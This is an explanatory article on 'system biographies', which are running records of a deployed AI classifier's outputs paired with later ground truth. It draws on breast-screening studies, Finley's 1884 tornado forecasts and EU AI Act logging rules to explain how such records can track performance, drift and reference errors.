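# System biographies: monitoring an AI system in use by recording its classifications and their outcomes

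## What a system biography is and how it differs from a benchmark

A system biography is a growing record of an AI system's outputs on real cases, each paired with the correct answer once that has been established. People who work with the system can use the record to check how often it has been right on a given type of case, and whether that is changing. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield proposed the idea for AI in healthcare in a 2022 paper, published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* in 2023 as *Holding AI to Account*. A benchmark, the more familiar way to judge an AI system, tests it on a fixed set of cases with known answers, usually before anyone relies on it.

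The idea grew out of breast screening in Britain. In the early 2000s, a publicly funded clinical trial there tested a computer-aided detection tool, which analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and marks possible abnormalities. Readers, typically radiologists, look at the film and these marks, or "prompts", and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Procter and colleagues call the tool a prototype. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, identify it as the R2 ImageChecker M1000, made by a Californian company. Alongside the trial, Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) studied the readers ethnographically, by watching them work. In *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, they argued that clinical trials tend to miss the social and collaborative side of medical work.

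The tool gave no reasons for its prompts, and in one study it produced about two per case on average, many of them false. Readers sometimes gave up on working out what a prompt meant ("I don't know why it's prompted that", one remarked), but often they explained a new prompt from their memory of earlier ones. Procter and colleagues report that the tool tended to put marks in certain places, "often along the edge of the film". A reader who had noticed this could discount a mark there. Alberdi and colleagues were already using the word "biography" for this in 2005. They write that over time readers came to believe they knew which features the tool would and would not prompt, and read films with that belief in mind. In their 2010 book chapter *Suspicious Minds*, Slack, Procter and colleagues connected this to trust, which they think depends partly on whether users can make sense of how a tool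 behaves.

### Why memory was not good enough

Procter and colleagues judged the biography that readers held in memory "partial and inaccurate". A tool's performance can vary by class of case, data source and setting, and it can change over time. Each reader sees only some of the cases and doesn't always learn their outcomes.

Alberdi and colleagues describe a pair of experiments that suggest how much harm a remembered rule can do. Most films carried at least one prompt from the tool, so a film with none stood out, and readers seem to have taken it as a sign that the case was normal. This was a sensible rule of thumb, because films without prompts usually were normal. The researchers then assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers deliberately chosen so that the tool had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's output, and nineteen others of similar experience saw them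 without it. The researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram. Readers with the tool caught 61% of the rest on average, and readers without it caught 73%. The gap was widest for cancers that the tool had left entirely unmarked.

The two groups were made up of different people, and the cases were deliberately chosen to be unfavourable to the tool, so the twelve points can't be used to estimate harm in an ordinary clinic. The researchers also could not rule out that readers simply paid less attention to unprompted films. But the readers' rule depends on how many unprompted films turn out to contain cancer, and of what kind, and no reader could have known that from memory.

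Procter and colleagues propose writing down the biography that individuals otherwise keep in their heads. The record would hold the system's outputs, the ground truth, and the decisions users made after seeing the outputs. Users could query it, including about a new case in front of them, and an organisation could use it to monitor the system for a decline. The users' decisions matter because, when a cancer is missed, the tool may have left it unmarked or the reader may have dismissed the tool's mark, and a record of outputs and outcomes alone could not separate these cases.

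They call this a "living biography" and leave building one to future work, so they have no evidence yet that clinicians would keep it up or make better decisions because of it.

Their later fieldwork has been in histopathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Histopathologists at two UK laboratories piloting an AI tool for prostate biopsies expected that any such tool would need continuing audit, for instance by rechecking a percentage of cases. One of them also worried that a count of the cases in which the AI "thought" a doctor had missed something might end up in that doctor's appraisal. The same worry applies to a record that includes users' decisions. *Some observations on the experience of AI decision support systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Procter, Rouncefield and Tolmie, draws on two years of research with histopathologists trying out such tools. It describes the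 tools' strengths, weaknesses and anomalies, and returns to accountability, transparency and trust. There is now better evidence that people in these jobs want something like a system biography, but the fieldwork consists of observation and interviews and does not include a working one.

### Reading a record: Finley's tornadoes

A classification assigns a case to one of a set of classes, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Ground truth is the best available determination of what the case really was, and it arrives after the system's output. In screening, it might be a biopsy result or a tumour found a year later. Each entry in the record covers one case. With only two classes, positive and negative, every entry falls into one of four boxes according to its classification and ground truth. The counts in those boxes make up the confusion table, and most of the usual performance measures are ratios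 of these counts.

The weather service kept this kind of record long before medicine did. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps stated twice a day whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He then checked each forecast against reports of funnel-shaped clouds. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools the results into one table, and *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) gives the same counts.

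| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (true positives, or hits) | 72 (false positives, or false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (false negatives, or misses) | 2,680 (true negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, now usually called accuracy. Over the whole table it is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%.

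The trouble is that tornadoes are rare, so the 2,680 easy cases swamp everything else. Four other ratios keep the rare cases in view:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Here it is 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags: 28 / 51, or 55%.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the system clears: 2,680 / 2,752, or 97.4%.
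- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 28 / 100, or 28%.

A forecaster who always says "no tornado" has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero, and so has no skill. Someone who issued 100 tornado warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect fewer than two hits, whereas Finley got 28. Stephenson concludes that Finley's forecasts had real skill, but adds that skill in this sense doesn't guarantee they were useful.

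Finley's critics used the same four counts but gave different answers about how much skill his forecasts showed. Gilbert divided the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228, and then corrected for lucky guesses to get 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the sensitivity and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions that drew a false alarm, which gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, arrived at 0.142. These scores weight hits and errors differently, and which is best depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. A record should therefore include the counts, because all of these scores can be calculated from them and none can be calculated from the 96.6% accuracy figure alone.

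Keeping the cases separable also helps. Murphy reprints the breakdown of Finley's forecasts, which covered three months and, in May, two lengths of time. The misses and the last two columns here come from those counts by subtraction and division.

| Forecasts | Occasions | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours ahead | 771 | 94.3% | 6 of 43 (14%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
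| April, 8 hours ahead | 934 | 98.2% | 11 of 25 (44%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| May, 8 hours ahead | 558 | 98.6% | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| May, 16 hours ahead | 540 | 95.2% | 3 of 22 (14%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The overall precision of 28% describes none of these rows well. A tornado warning in March was right about one time in seven, and an eight-hour warning in May was right four times in five. The table alone can't show why. Finley may have been learning, spring storms may be easier to predict later in the season, or the difference may be luck, since one of the rows has only ten warnings.

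The ground truth was also unreliable. Finley wrote that about 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts and that the reports were incomplete. Stephenson thinks this is the most likely reason Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as anyone reported. If so, some of the 72 false alarms were real tornadoes that nobody reported, and the true precision was higher than 28%.

### Probabilities and drift

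Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but many AI systems attach a probability to each output, so their calibration can also be measured. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in five of the cases it gives a 20% chance of cancer turn out to be cancer. Good calibration is useful but not enough. A forecaster who gave a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion in 1884 would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole period but no help in deciding when to take shelter.

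All of these figures can change even when the software stays the same, because the world the cases come from changes. This is called drift, and there are three kinds.

Data drift is a change in the features of the cases the system receives. For example, a clinic might buy a new X-ray machine whose images differ in contrast from the ones the developers used.

Prevalence drift is a change in the share of cases that are truly positive. For example, if a screening programme starts inviting older women, the number of cancers per thousand films will probably rise.

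Concept drift is a change in the relation between a case's features and its true class. For example, if pathologists change the criteria that separate a harmless growth from an early cancer, the same image can belong to a different class than before.

Procter and colleagues discuss data drift and concept drift as things a system biography should help to catch. In practice the kinds of drift overlap (older women have more breast cancer and also different-looking mammograms), but they affect the figures differently. Prevalence drift, a change in how common cancer is among the cases, is the easiest to follow with arithmetic. An imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% is given 180 cases, of which 60 are cancers. It flags 54 of the cancers and 12 of the 120 normal cases, so its precision is 54 / 66, or 82%. If the same tool is given 18,000 cases, of which 1% are cancers,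 it flags 162 of the 180 cancers but also 1,782 of the 17,820 normal cases, and its precision falls to 162 / 1,944, or about 8%. The tool is still as good at telling a cancer from a normal film, but eleven in twelve of the prompts it gives the reader are now wrong.

### One score or a growing record

The first of those two imaginary case sets has the same mix as the one in the British trial, which used 60 cancers and 120 normal cases. Trials and benchmarks routinely contain far more disease than a clinic sees, because researchers would otherwise have to collect an unmanageable number of cases to get enough positive ones. The score therefore depends on which cases were chosen. Alberdi and colleagues saw this with a single tool. On the trial's 180 cases, it made no statistically significant difference to the readers' sensitivity, apparently because it helped with the easier cancers and hurt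 with the harder ones, and the effects cancelled out. On the follow-up set, which had a disproportionate number of cancers that the tool had missed, only the harmful effect remained. They write that the net effect in ordinary use, with another mix of cases and readers, might be positive, negative or null.

A benchmark score is also a measurement at one moment, so it doesn't change if the clinic later replaces its X-ray machine. A system biography records the cases the clinic actually sees, in the proportions in which they occur, and its figures can reflect such a change because new entries keep arriving. But nobody selects the cases, so rare and difficult ones appear only by chance, and nobody reads the same film both with and without the tool, as the readers in the trial did. A biography also accumulates evidence slowly. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a clinic has to screen about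 6,000 women to record as many cancers as the trial included in its 180 cases.

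## What each entry holds, who keeps the record and who can inspect it

A system biography fills up slowly, so people may return to an entry years later with questions that nobody had in mind when it was written. By then, details left out of the entry often can't be recovered. The draft international standard on logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that, for AI logs in general, developers can't fully know what they need to log until the system is running.

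The table shows one complete entry, for an imaginary woman at a breast screening clinic. The clinic's AI tool gives each set of films a score between 0 and 1, and marks the films if the score reaches a threshold. Her score was below the threshold, and the person who read her films didn't recall her. About fourteen months later, another hospital diagnosed her with cancer.

| Field | This entry | What nobody can work out without it |
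|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | B-20871 (the clinic keeps the key to her name elsewhere) | Whether the tool was right, because nothing connects its output to her diagnosis |
| Time of output | 4 March 2025, 10:42 | Whether performance is changing, and whether the output came before the diagnosis |
| Input | Reference to four stored images; age 57; X-ray machine 2 | How another version would do on the same films, and whether errors cluster by age or machine |
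| Version | 3.1 | Which errors belong to the current software and which to an older one |
| Raw score | 0.54 | Calibration, and what a different threshold would have caught |
| Threshold | 0.60 | Whether a rise in marks came from a new setting or from different films |
| Output shown | No mark | Whether the tool's result reached the reader correctly |
| What the reader saw and decided | Films alone: no recall. Films with the tool's output: no recall | Whether the tool changed the reader's mind |
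| Action taken | Routine invitation in three years | Which women had further tests and which did not |
| Ground truth | Invasive cancer, left breast, diagnosed 20 May 2026 | Which box of the confusion table the case belongs in |
| Source and arrival | Biopsy at another hospital; reached the clinic through a cancer registry on 3 September 2026 | How far to trust the diagnosis, and how long outcomes usually take |
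| Later revisions | 12 October 2026: a second pathologist changed the tumour's grade from 2 to 3 | Whether an old figure changed because someone revised a diagnosis |

The entry is a false negative, but the clinic could not have known that before September 2026. If it had assumed that every woman it didn't recall was healthy, it would have counted this entry as a true negative for eighteen months.

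The raw score is easy to leave out because the reader may never see it. In this case, it shows that the tool would have marked her films at a threshold of 0.50. With the scores and outcomes of all its cases, a clinic can estimate, without running the tool again, how many more cancers and how many more healthy women a lower threshold would have flagged. It couldn't do this if the record held only "mark" or "no mark".

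Logging only the cases in which the tool raised an alarm also leaves out the cases it missed. If Finley had recorded only the 100 occasions on which he forecast a tornado, he could still have calculated his precision of 28%, but not his sensitivity, because he would have had no record of the 23 tornadoes he missed.

The version field can be hard to fill in. A version is one fixed combination of model, threshold, instructions and input processing, and the hospital may not know when one of these changes. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the company behind a general-purpose model can retrain it, and so alter a medical tool built on it, without the hospital doing anything. The firm that built the tool may not know either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank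 on hiring software that relies on another company's model. They describe how the software's provider can lack evidence it needs because the model's maker doesn't disclose enough. A hospital in this position could run the same few cases through the tool every week and log any change in the scores. This would reveal many unannounced updates, but not what had changed in them.

### Fixing the output before the truth arrives

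Everything in the entry down to the action taken should be final before anyone knows the diagnosis. Suppose the clinic had stored only the films and ran the tool on them after hearing about the cancer. The clinic might use a newer version, perhaps one trained on those same films, or someone might decide that 0.54 was close enough to count as a mark. Either would make the tool look better than it was in March 2025, even if everyone was honest. Similarly, a reader who hears about the cancer may sincerely remember having had doubts about the film.

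*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building the most advanced AI models should follow a similar rule and record each decision before anyone acts on it. If staff log an objection only afterwards, the record can show that someone heard it but not that it could have changed anything. The same reasoning applies to the reader's two opinions in the table. The first is informative only if the reader commits to it before seeing the tool's output.

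Corrections should be added as new lines. When the second pathologist changed the tumour's grade in October 2026, the clinic added a line with the date and source and left the September line unchanged. An auditor can therefore recalculate any figure the clinic reported in September from the entries it had then. Overwriting entries would also hide suspicious patterns, such as corrections that nearly always turn the tool's errors into successes.

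A database administrator can usually get around a rule against overwriting, which is why some record-keepers add a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

fingerprint *n* = H(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

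As a toy example, let H multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new score in hundredths, and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, scores of 54, 18 and 75 give the fingerprints 54, 96 and 47. If someone later changes the first score to 64, the fingerprints become 64, 66 and 37, so anyone who noted the final 47 can tell that something earlier in the record has changed. A forger could easily restore the final 47 in this example by adjusting a second score. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce fingerprints of 256 binary digits, and there is no known practical way to construct a different record with the same fingerprint.

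Whoever controls the whole database can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so the clinic has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the clinic, who needn't see any patient data. The chain still can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or a case that nobody entered. An auditor can check for missing cases by comparing the number of entries with the number of women who attended for screening.

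A record that nobody may delete from can also conflict with privacy law, which sometimes gives people a right to erasure. One possible solution is to keep personal details in a separate store and put in the chain only a fingerprint calculated from those details and a random number. If the clinic later deletes both the details and the random number, the chain still works, and nobody has a practical way to recover the details from the fingerprint. It is less clear whether a regulator would accept this as full erasure.

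### When the output and the outcome never meet

An entry's classification and outcome usually begin in different databases. The clinic's imaging system holds the tool's score, while a laboratory or a hospital in another city holds the diagnosis. Linking the two can fail because the tool's supplier logged its own request number instead of the patient's number, because two hospitals merged and renumbered their patients, or because the patient changed her name or moved away.

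These losses tend to make the tool look better than it is. For example, a tool might flag 40 of 50 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%. The clinic biopsies those 40 women itself within weeks, so all 40 results reach the record. The other ten cancers are diagnosed a year or two later, six of them at hospitals whose results never reach the clinic. The record therefore contains only 44 cancers, and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 40 / 44, or 91%. A clinic that publishes a sensitivity should also publish how many entries it could not match to an outcome, separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

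Routine deletion can have the same effect. If the clinic deleted its logs after six months, the output of 4 March 2025 would be gone by mid-September 2025, almost a year before the diagnosis arrived. Most flagged cases would have their biopsy results before the logs were deleted. The European Union's AI Act sets six months as the minimum retention period.

### What the law requires

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and recruitment tools. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or sells a system under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Many of its requirements concern event logs, which can be complete without including any diagnoses.

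Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the article, explains that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the data to record. Khan and Saeed interpret the requirement for medical AI as covering versions, inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. Their list includes most of the table above, but it doesn't include a diagnosis for every patient.

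Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system according to its instructions and report risks and serious incidents. A breast screening clinic could reasonably argue that several years is suitable, but the Act doesn't specify that.

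Article 72, reprinted in a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), comes closest to requiring a record of outcomes. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. But the article refers only to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. It doesn't require a hospital to send its diagnoses to the provider, or the provider to check each output against the correct answer. A provider could probably comply with a much less detailed record than a system biography.

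Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

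The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, so the article appears to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the postponement does delay the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the requirements that this monitoring is supposed to check, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect before the later dates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance, with a template for the monitoring plan.

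The amended Act also leaves gaps. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit some duties, potentially including those in Articles 12 and 19, where existing safety law gives at least equal protection.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 should eventually give engineers more detail about logs. In the 2025 draft, the events that trigger a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks, model drift and human oversight. The draft does not list the arrival of a correct answer separately. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment.

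Spain's guideline isn't binding, but it covers results in more detail. AESIA advises providers to keep a history of test scores, and gives the example of a system whose accuracy is 99.8%, then 99.6%, then 99.2%. Each score is above the minimum of 98%, so the decline shows only in the history. For a tool that recommends employees for promotion, where it is hard to tell whether a refusal was right, AESIA suggests that the personnel team assess a sample of employees without the tool and compare their decisions with the tool's. These checks are periodic, and the personnel team may be wrong too. Under the guideline, deployers mainly report incidents and odd behaviour to the provider.

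In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on reviewing medical AI before it goes on sale. It had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer can also agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which sets out how it may later modify the software. Such a plan could help a hospital interpret the version field, but it doesn't supply the outcomes. After reviewing 22 studies and federal rules, Conteh and colleagues conclude that surveillance after sale is a critical gap and that no single body oversees a product over its whole life.

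### What practitioners told NIST

An organisation that wants to do more than the law requires will find little to copy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe what is missing. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government.

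Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. One thought that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". A model's developer also may not learn how customers use it, and those customers can't see much of what is inside it. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, adds that organisations struggle to detect drift and that their logs are scattered across different systems. A hospital trying to link a score to a biopsy result would face both problems.

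Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. A system biography mostly serves the first, though recording users' decisions also gives some evidence of how people work with the tool. This human side made up a larger share of the comments from the workshops than of those from the papers, and the researchers suggest it may be underexplored. The report concentrates on generative AI and collects opinions and excerpts, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how many organisations monitor their systems.

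### Who should hold the record

The vendor is in the best position to record versions and raw scores, and it may see cases from hundreds of hospitals. But it often doesn't learn the diagnosis, and it has a commercial interest in making the tool look good. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A vendor could similarly keep difficult films out of the record by declaring them unsuitable for analysis. If the vendor holds the only copy, a hospital that changes supplier may lose its evidence about the old tool.

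A hospital has the readers' decisions and many of the diagnoses, and if it keeps the record, patient data needn't leave the hospital. It also has good reason to find out whether a tool is failing its patients. But the same record would expose mistakes by its own staff, who may worry about their appraisals. And a single hospital sees few cases of any rare cancer, so it could take many years to notice that a tool keeps missing that cancer.

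An independent registry could pool cases from many hospitals and follow patients who move between them. Cancer and joint-replacement registries already collect diagnoses and implant records in roughly this way. A registry for AI tools would not sell the tools, and its records would not measure its own staff's performance. But someone would have to pay for it, and hospitals would have to send their entries in a common format.

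It would also create a large store of linked health data, and removing names would not make the data anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity could be enough for an outsider to identify a system's users. They also cite legal barriers to sharing logs, such as consent requirements and confidentiality promises made to business customers.

Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. The EU's AI Office can order some companies to preserve data, mainly those that build systems on their own general-purpose models or run very large online platforms. Neither power gives independent researchers access.

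Rosenbacke and colleagues propose different levels of access to their decision records. A supervisor could read everything, the public could read a summary, and nobody could keep the existence of a record secret. In screening, auditors might see individual entries, while the public might see the confusion table for each version and the number of unmatched cases.

The three possible holders could also share the work of keeping the record. The vendor could sign and timestamp each output, the hospital could add the decision and the diagnosis, and the registry could keep the fingerprints and a copy without names. A holder who wanted to change an old entry unnoticed would then need the help of the other two.

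## Where the ground truth comes from and how its errors distort the figures

The biopsy behind entry B-20871 leaves little doubt that the woman had cancer. Most entries rest on weaker evidence, because biopsies are invasive and doctors rarely do them on women who seem healthy. Other sources of ground truth may be cheaper or quicker, but each is prone to its own kinds of error.

| Source | Cost | Typical wait | Common errors |
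|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive test, such as a biopsy | High, with some risk to the patient | Days to weeks | The needle misses the tumour |
| Later event, such as a cancer diagnosis within three years | Low, if a registry already collects it | Months to years | The tumour may have started after the film |
| Expert panel | High | Days to weeks | Experts disagree, or all miss the same thing |
| Routine report | Almost none, since someone writes it anyway | Hours to days | One busy reader, who may have seen the AI's output |
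| Successful appeal or dispute | Low for the organisation, high for the person appealing | Weeks to years | Most people who suffer an error never appeal |
| Label that a language model extracts from a report | Very low | Seconds, once the report exists | Every error in the report, plus misreadings |

Doctors can sometimes use a stronger test in place of a definitive one. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared an AI tool with radiologists on chest X-rays of injured patients. The ground truth came from the reports of CT scans taken around the same time. A CT scan shows far more than an X-ray of someone lying on their back, but the same doctor sometimes wrote the reports for both and could have carried a mistake from one to the other.

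Expert panels are less reliable than they sound. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists independently looked for errors in radiology reports. At one hospital they agreed on 97.9% of reports, but errors were rare, so most of this was easy agreement that nothing was wrong. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

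The radiologists agreed on 97.9% of reports, but two people flagging errors at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90.5%. Kappa was therefore (0.979 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the positive cases alone, the radiologists' agreement was 79%.

Appeals matter most where no test exists, as with decisions about welfare benefits. They can reveal only wrongful refusals, because someone wrongly granted a benefit has no reason to appeal. A tribunal may also see documents that the AI never had, in which case a reversal doesn't mean that the AI misjudged the evidence it was given.

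Routine reports are the obvious source of labels for nearly every case. Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues (2020), in *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring*, proposed monitoring radiology AI this way. They accepted that these labels are generally worse than those from experts who review the images for the purpose, but such reviews are expensive and don't provide continuous monitoring. They also suggested linking each finding in a report to its place on the image to make the labels more precise. Under their proposal, a tool performs as expected if, for example, it agrees with the radiologist, which is a weaker standard than being right.

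### Language models as labellers

Radiologists mostly write reports in free text, which has to be converted into a "yes" or "no". Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used 332,809 head scans from 37 American practices to evaluate a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Reading the reports at one a minute would have taken a person about 5,500 hours, so they used a version of GPT-4 Turbo to extract the data.

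The American College of Radiology has built a national registry, Assess-AI, on the same principle. Coombs and colleagues published its design in August 2026. Each hospital removes patients' identities and submits details of the scan, the AI tool's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model then answers a question about the report. In an example from the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the model must answer "positive" or "negative" when asked whether the radiologist reports a haemorrhage. The registry compares this answer with the tool's result, and shows the hospital its rates of agreement and disagreement next to those of similar hospitals.

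The College calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. In its FAQs, the College acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and describes testing and continued monitoring of the models, but gives no error rate for the labels.

When the tool and the label disagree, the hospital can investigate the case locally, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) add that the reviewers' findings go back into the monitoring process and warn that the labelling may be unreliable.

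Language models differ in how well they read reports. In *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate* (Flanders, 2025), five models looked for haemorrhage in reports, and kappa between them ranged from 0.1 to 0.79. Their majority vote had an agreement of 0.68 with a manual review of 390 reports, and this rose to 0.75 without the two weakest models. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine models on reports of 29,766 head scans from fourteen hospitals and concluded that a group of medium and large models was more reliable than any single model.

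Some of the difficulty comes from radiology reports that are neither positive nor negative, such as one that mentions a "possible small bleed". *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) allowed an "indeterminate" label for some scans. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes reports on bone X-rays, counted uncertain findings as positive and unmentioned ones as negative. Either rule is defensible, but switching between them would change the tool's measured performance.

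A language model that reads every radiology report correctly will still reproduce the radiologists' errors. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026), three models extracted the degree of narrowing in patients' arteries from reports. Their labels matched radiologists' annotations of the reports almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.957 to 0.969. Against invasive angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays, kappa was only 0.411 to 0.453. The two comparisons used different groups of patients, but the models' misreadings are probably too rare to explain much of the gap. Most of it seems to come from differences between the radiologists' reports and the angiograms.

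### How an imperfect reference changes the figures

Statisticians use "reference" to mean the source they score a test against. Suppose a clinic sees 20,000 patients, of whom 5% have cancer, and uses an AI tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The clinic takes its ground truth from a reference with the same sensitivity and a higher specificity of 98%.

For now, we assume that the reference's errors are independent of the tool's. Among patients with cancer, the reference is as likely to miss those the tool detected as those it missed, and the same goes for false alarms among healthy patients.

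Of the 1,000 patients with cancer, the reference labels 900 as positive, and the tool flags 810 (90%) of those. Of the 19,000 healthy patients, the reference wrongly labels 380 (2%) as positive, and the tool flags 19 (5%) of those. The record therefore contains 1,280 positives, of which the tool flagged 829. The tool's apparent sensitivity is 829 / 1,280, or 65%.

In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *S* and *C* are the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and *s* and *c* are the reference's:

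apparent sensitivity = [*pSs* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *c*)] / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

The reference's false positives cause the drop in apparent sensitivity. About 30% of the patients it labels as having cancer are healthy. The tool correctly leaves most of them unflagged, and each one appears in the record as a miss. If the reference had a specificity of 100%, the terms containing (1 − *c*) would be zero and the apparent sensitivity would be exactly 90%, however many cancers the reference missed. Those missed cancers would lower the tool's apparent precision, because some of its correct flags would be recorded as false alarms.

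Apparent sensitivity also depends heavily on prevalence. With the same tool and the same reference, it would be 86% if a third of the cases were cancers, as in the British trial, and 32% if 1% were. A clinic that started seeing healthier patients might wrongly conclude that its tool had become much worse at detecting cancer.

The clinic can calculate the true sensitivity from its counts if it knows the reference's error rates. But the result depends heavily on those rates. If the clinic believed its reference was 99% specific when it was actually 98% specific, its corrected estimate of sensitivity would be 75% instead of 90%.

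### When the tool and the reference make the same mistakes

It is often unrealistic to assume that the AI's errors are independent of errors in the ground truth. A faint tumour is hard for both software and radiologists to see, so they tend to miss the same cancers even if neither knows what the other decided. Their errors become more correlated if the person who sets the label has seen the AI's output.

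Suppose that the reference in the example is a reader who is influenced by the tool's output. The reader makes as many errors as before, missing 100 cancers and wrongly reporting cancer in 380 healthy patients. But the tool also misses 80 of those 100 cancers and flags 350 of those 380 healthy patients.

| | Truth | Reference with independent errors | Reference with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
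| Patients labelled as having cancer | 1,000 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 900 | 829 | 1,230 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 65% | 96% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Precision | 49% | 45% | 66% |

The two references are equally accurate, but one makes the tool look much worse than it is and the other makes it look better. The clinic therefore needs to know both how often a reference is wrong and whether it tends to be wrong about the same cases as the tool.

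In experiments by Alberdi and colleagues, readers who had the tool's output missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it. A clinic that used the aided readers' decisions as ground truth would have recorded more of the tool's misses as true negatives.

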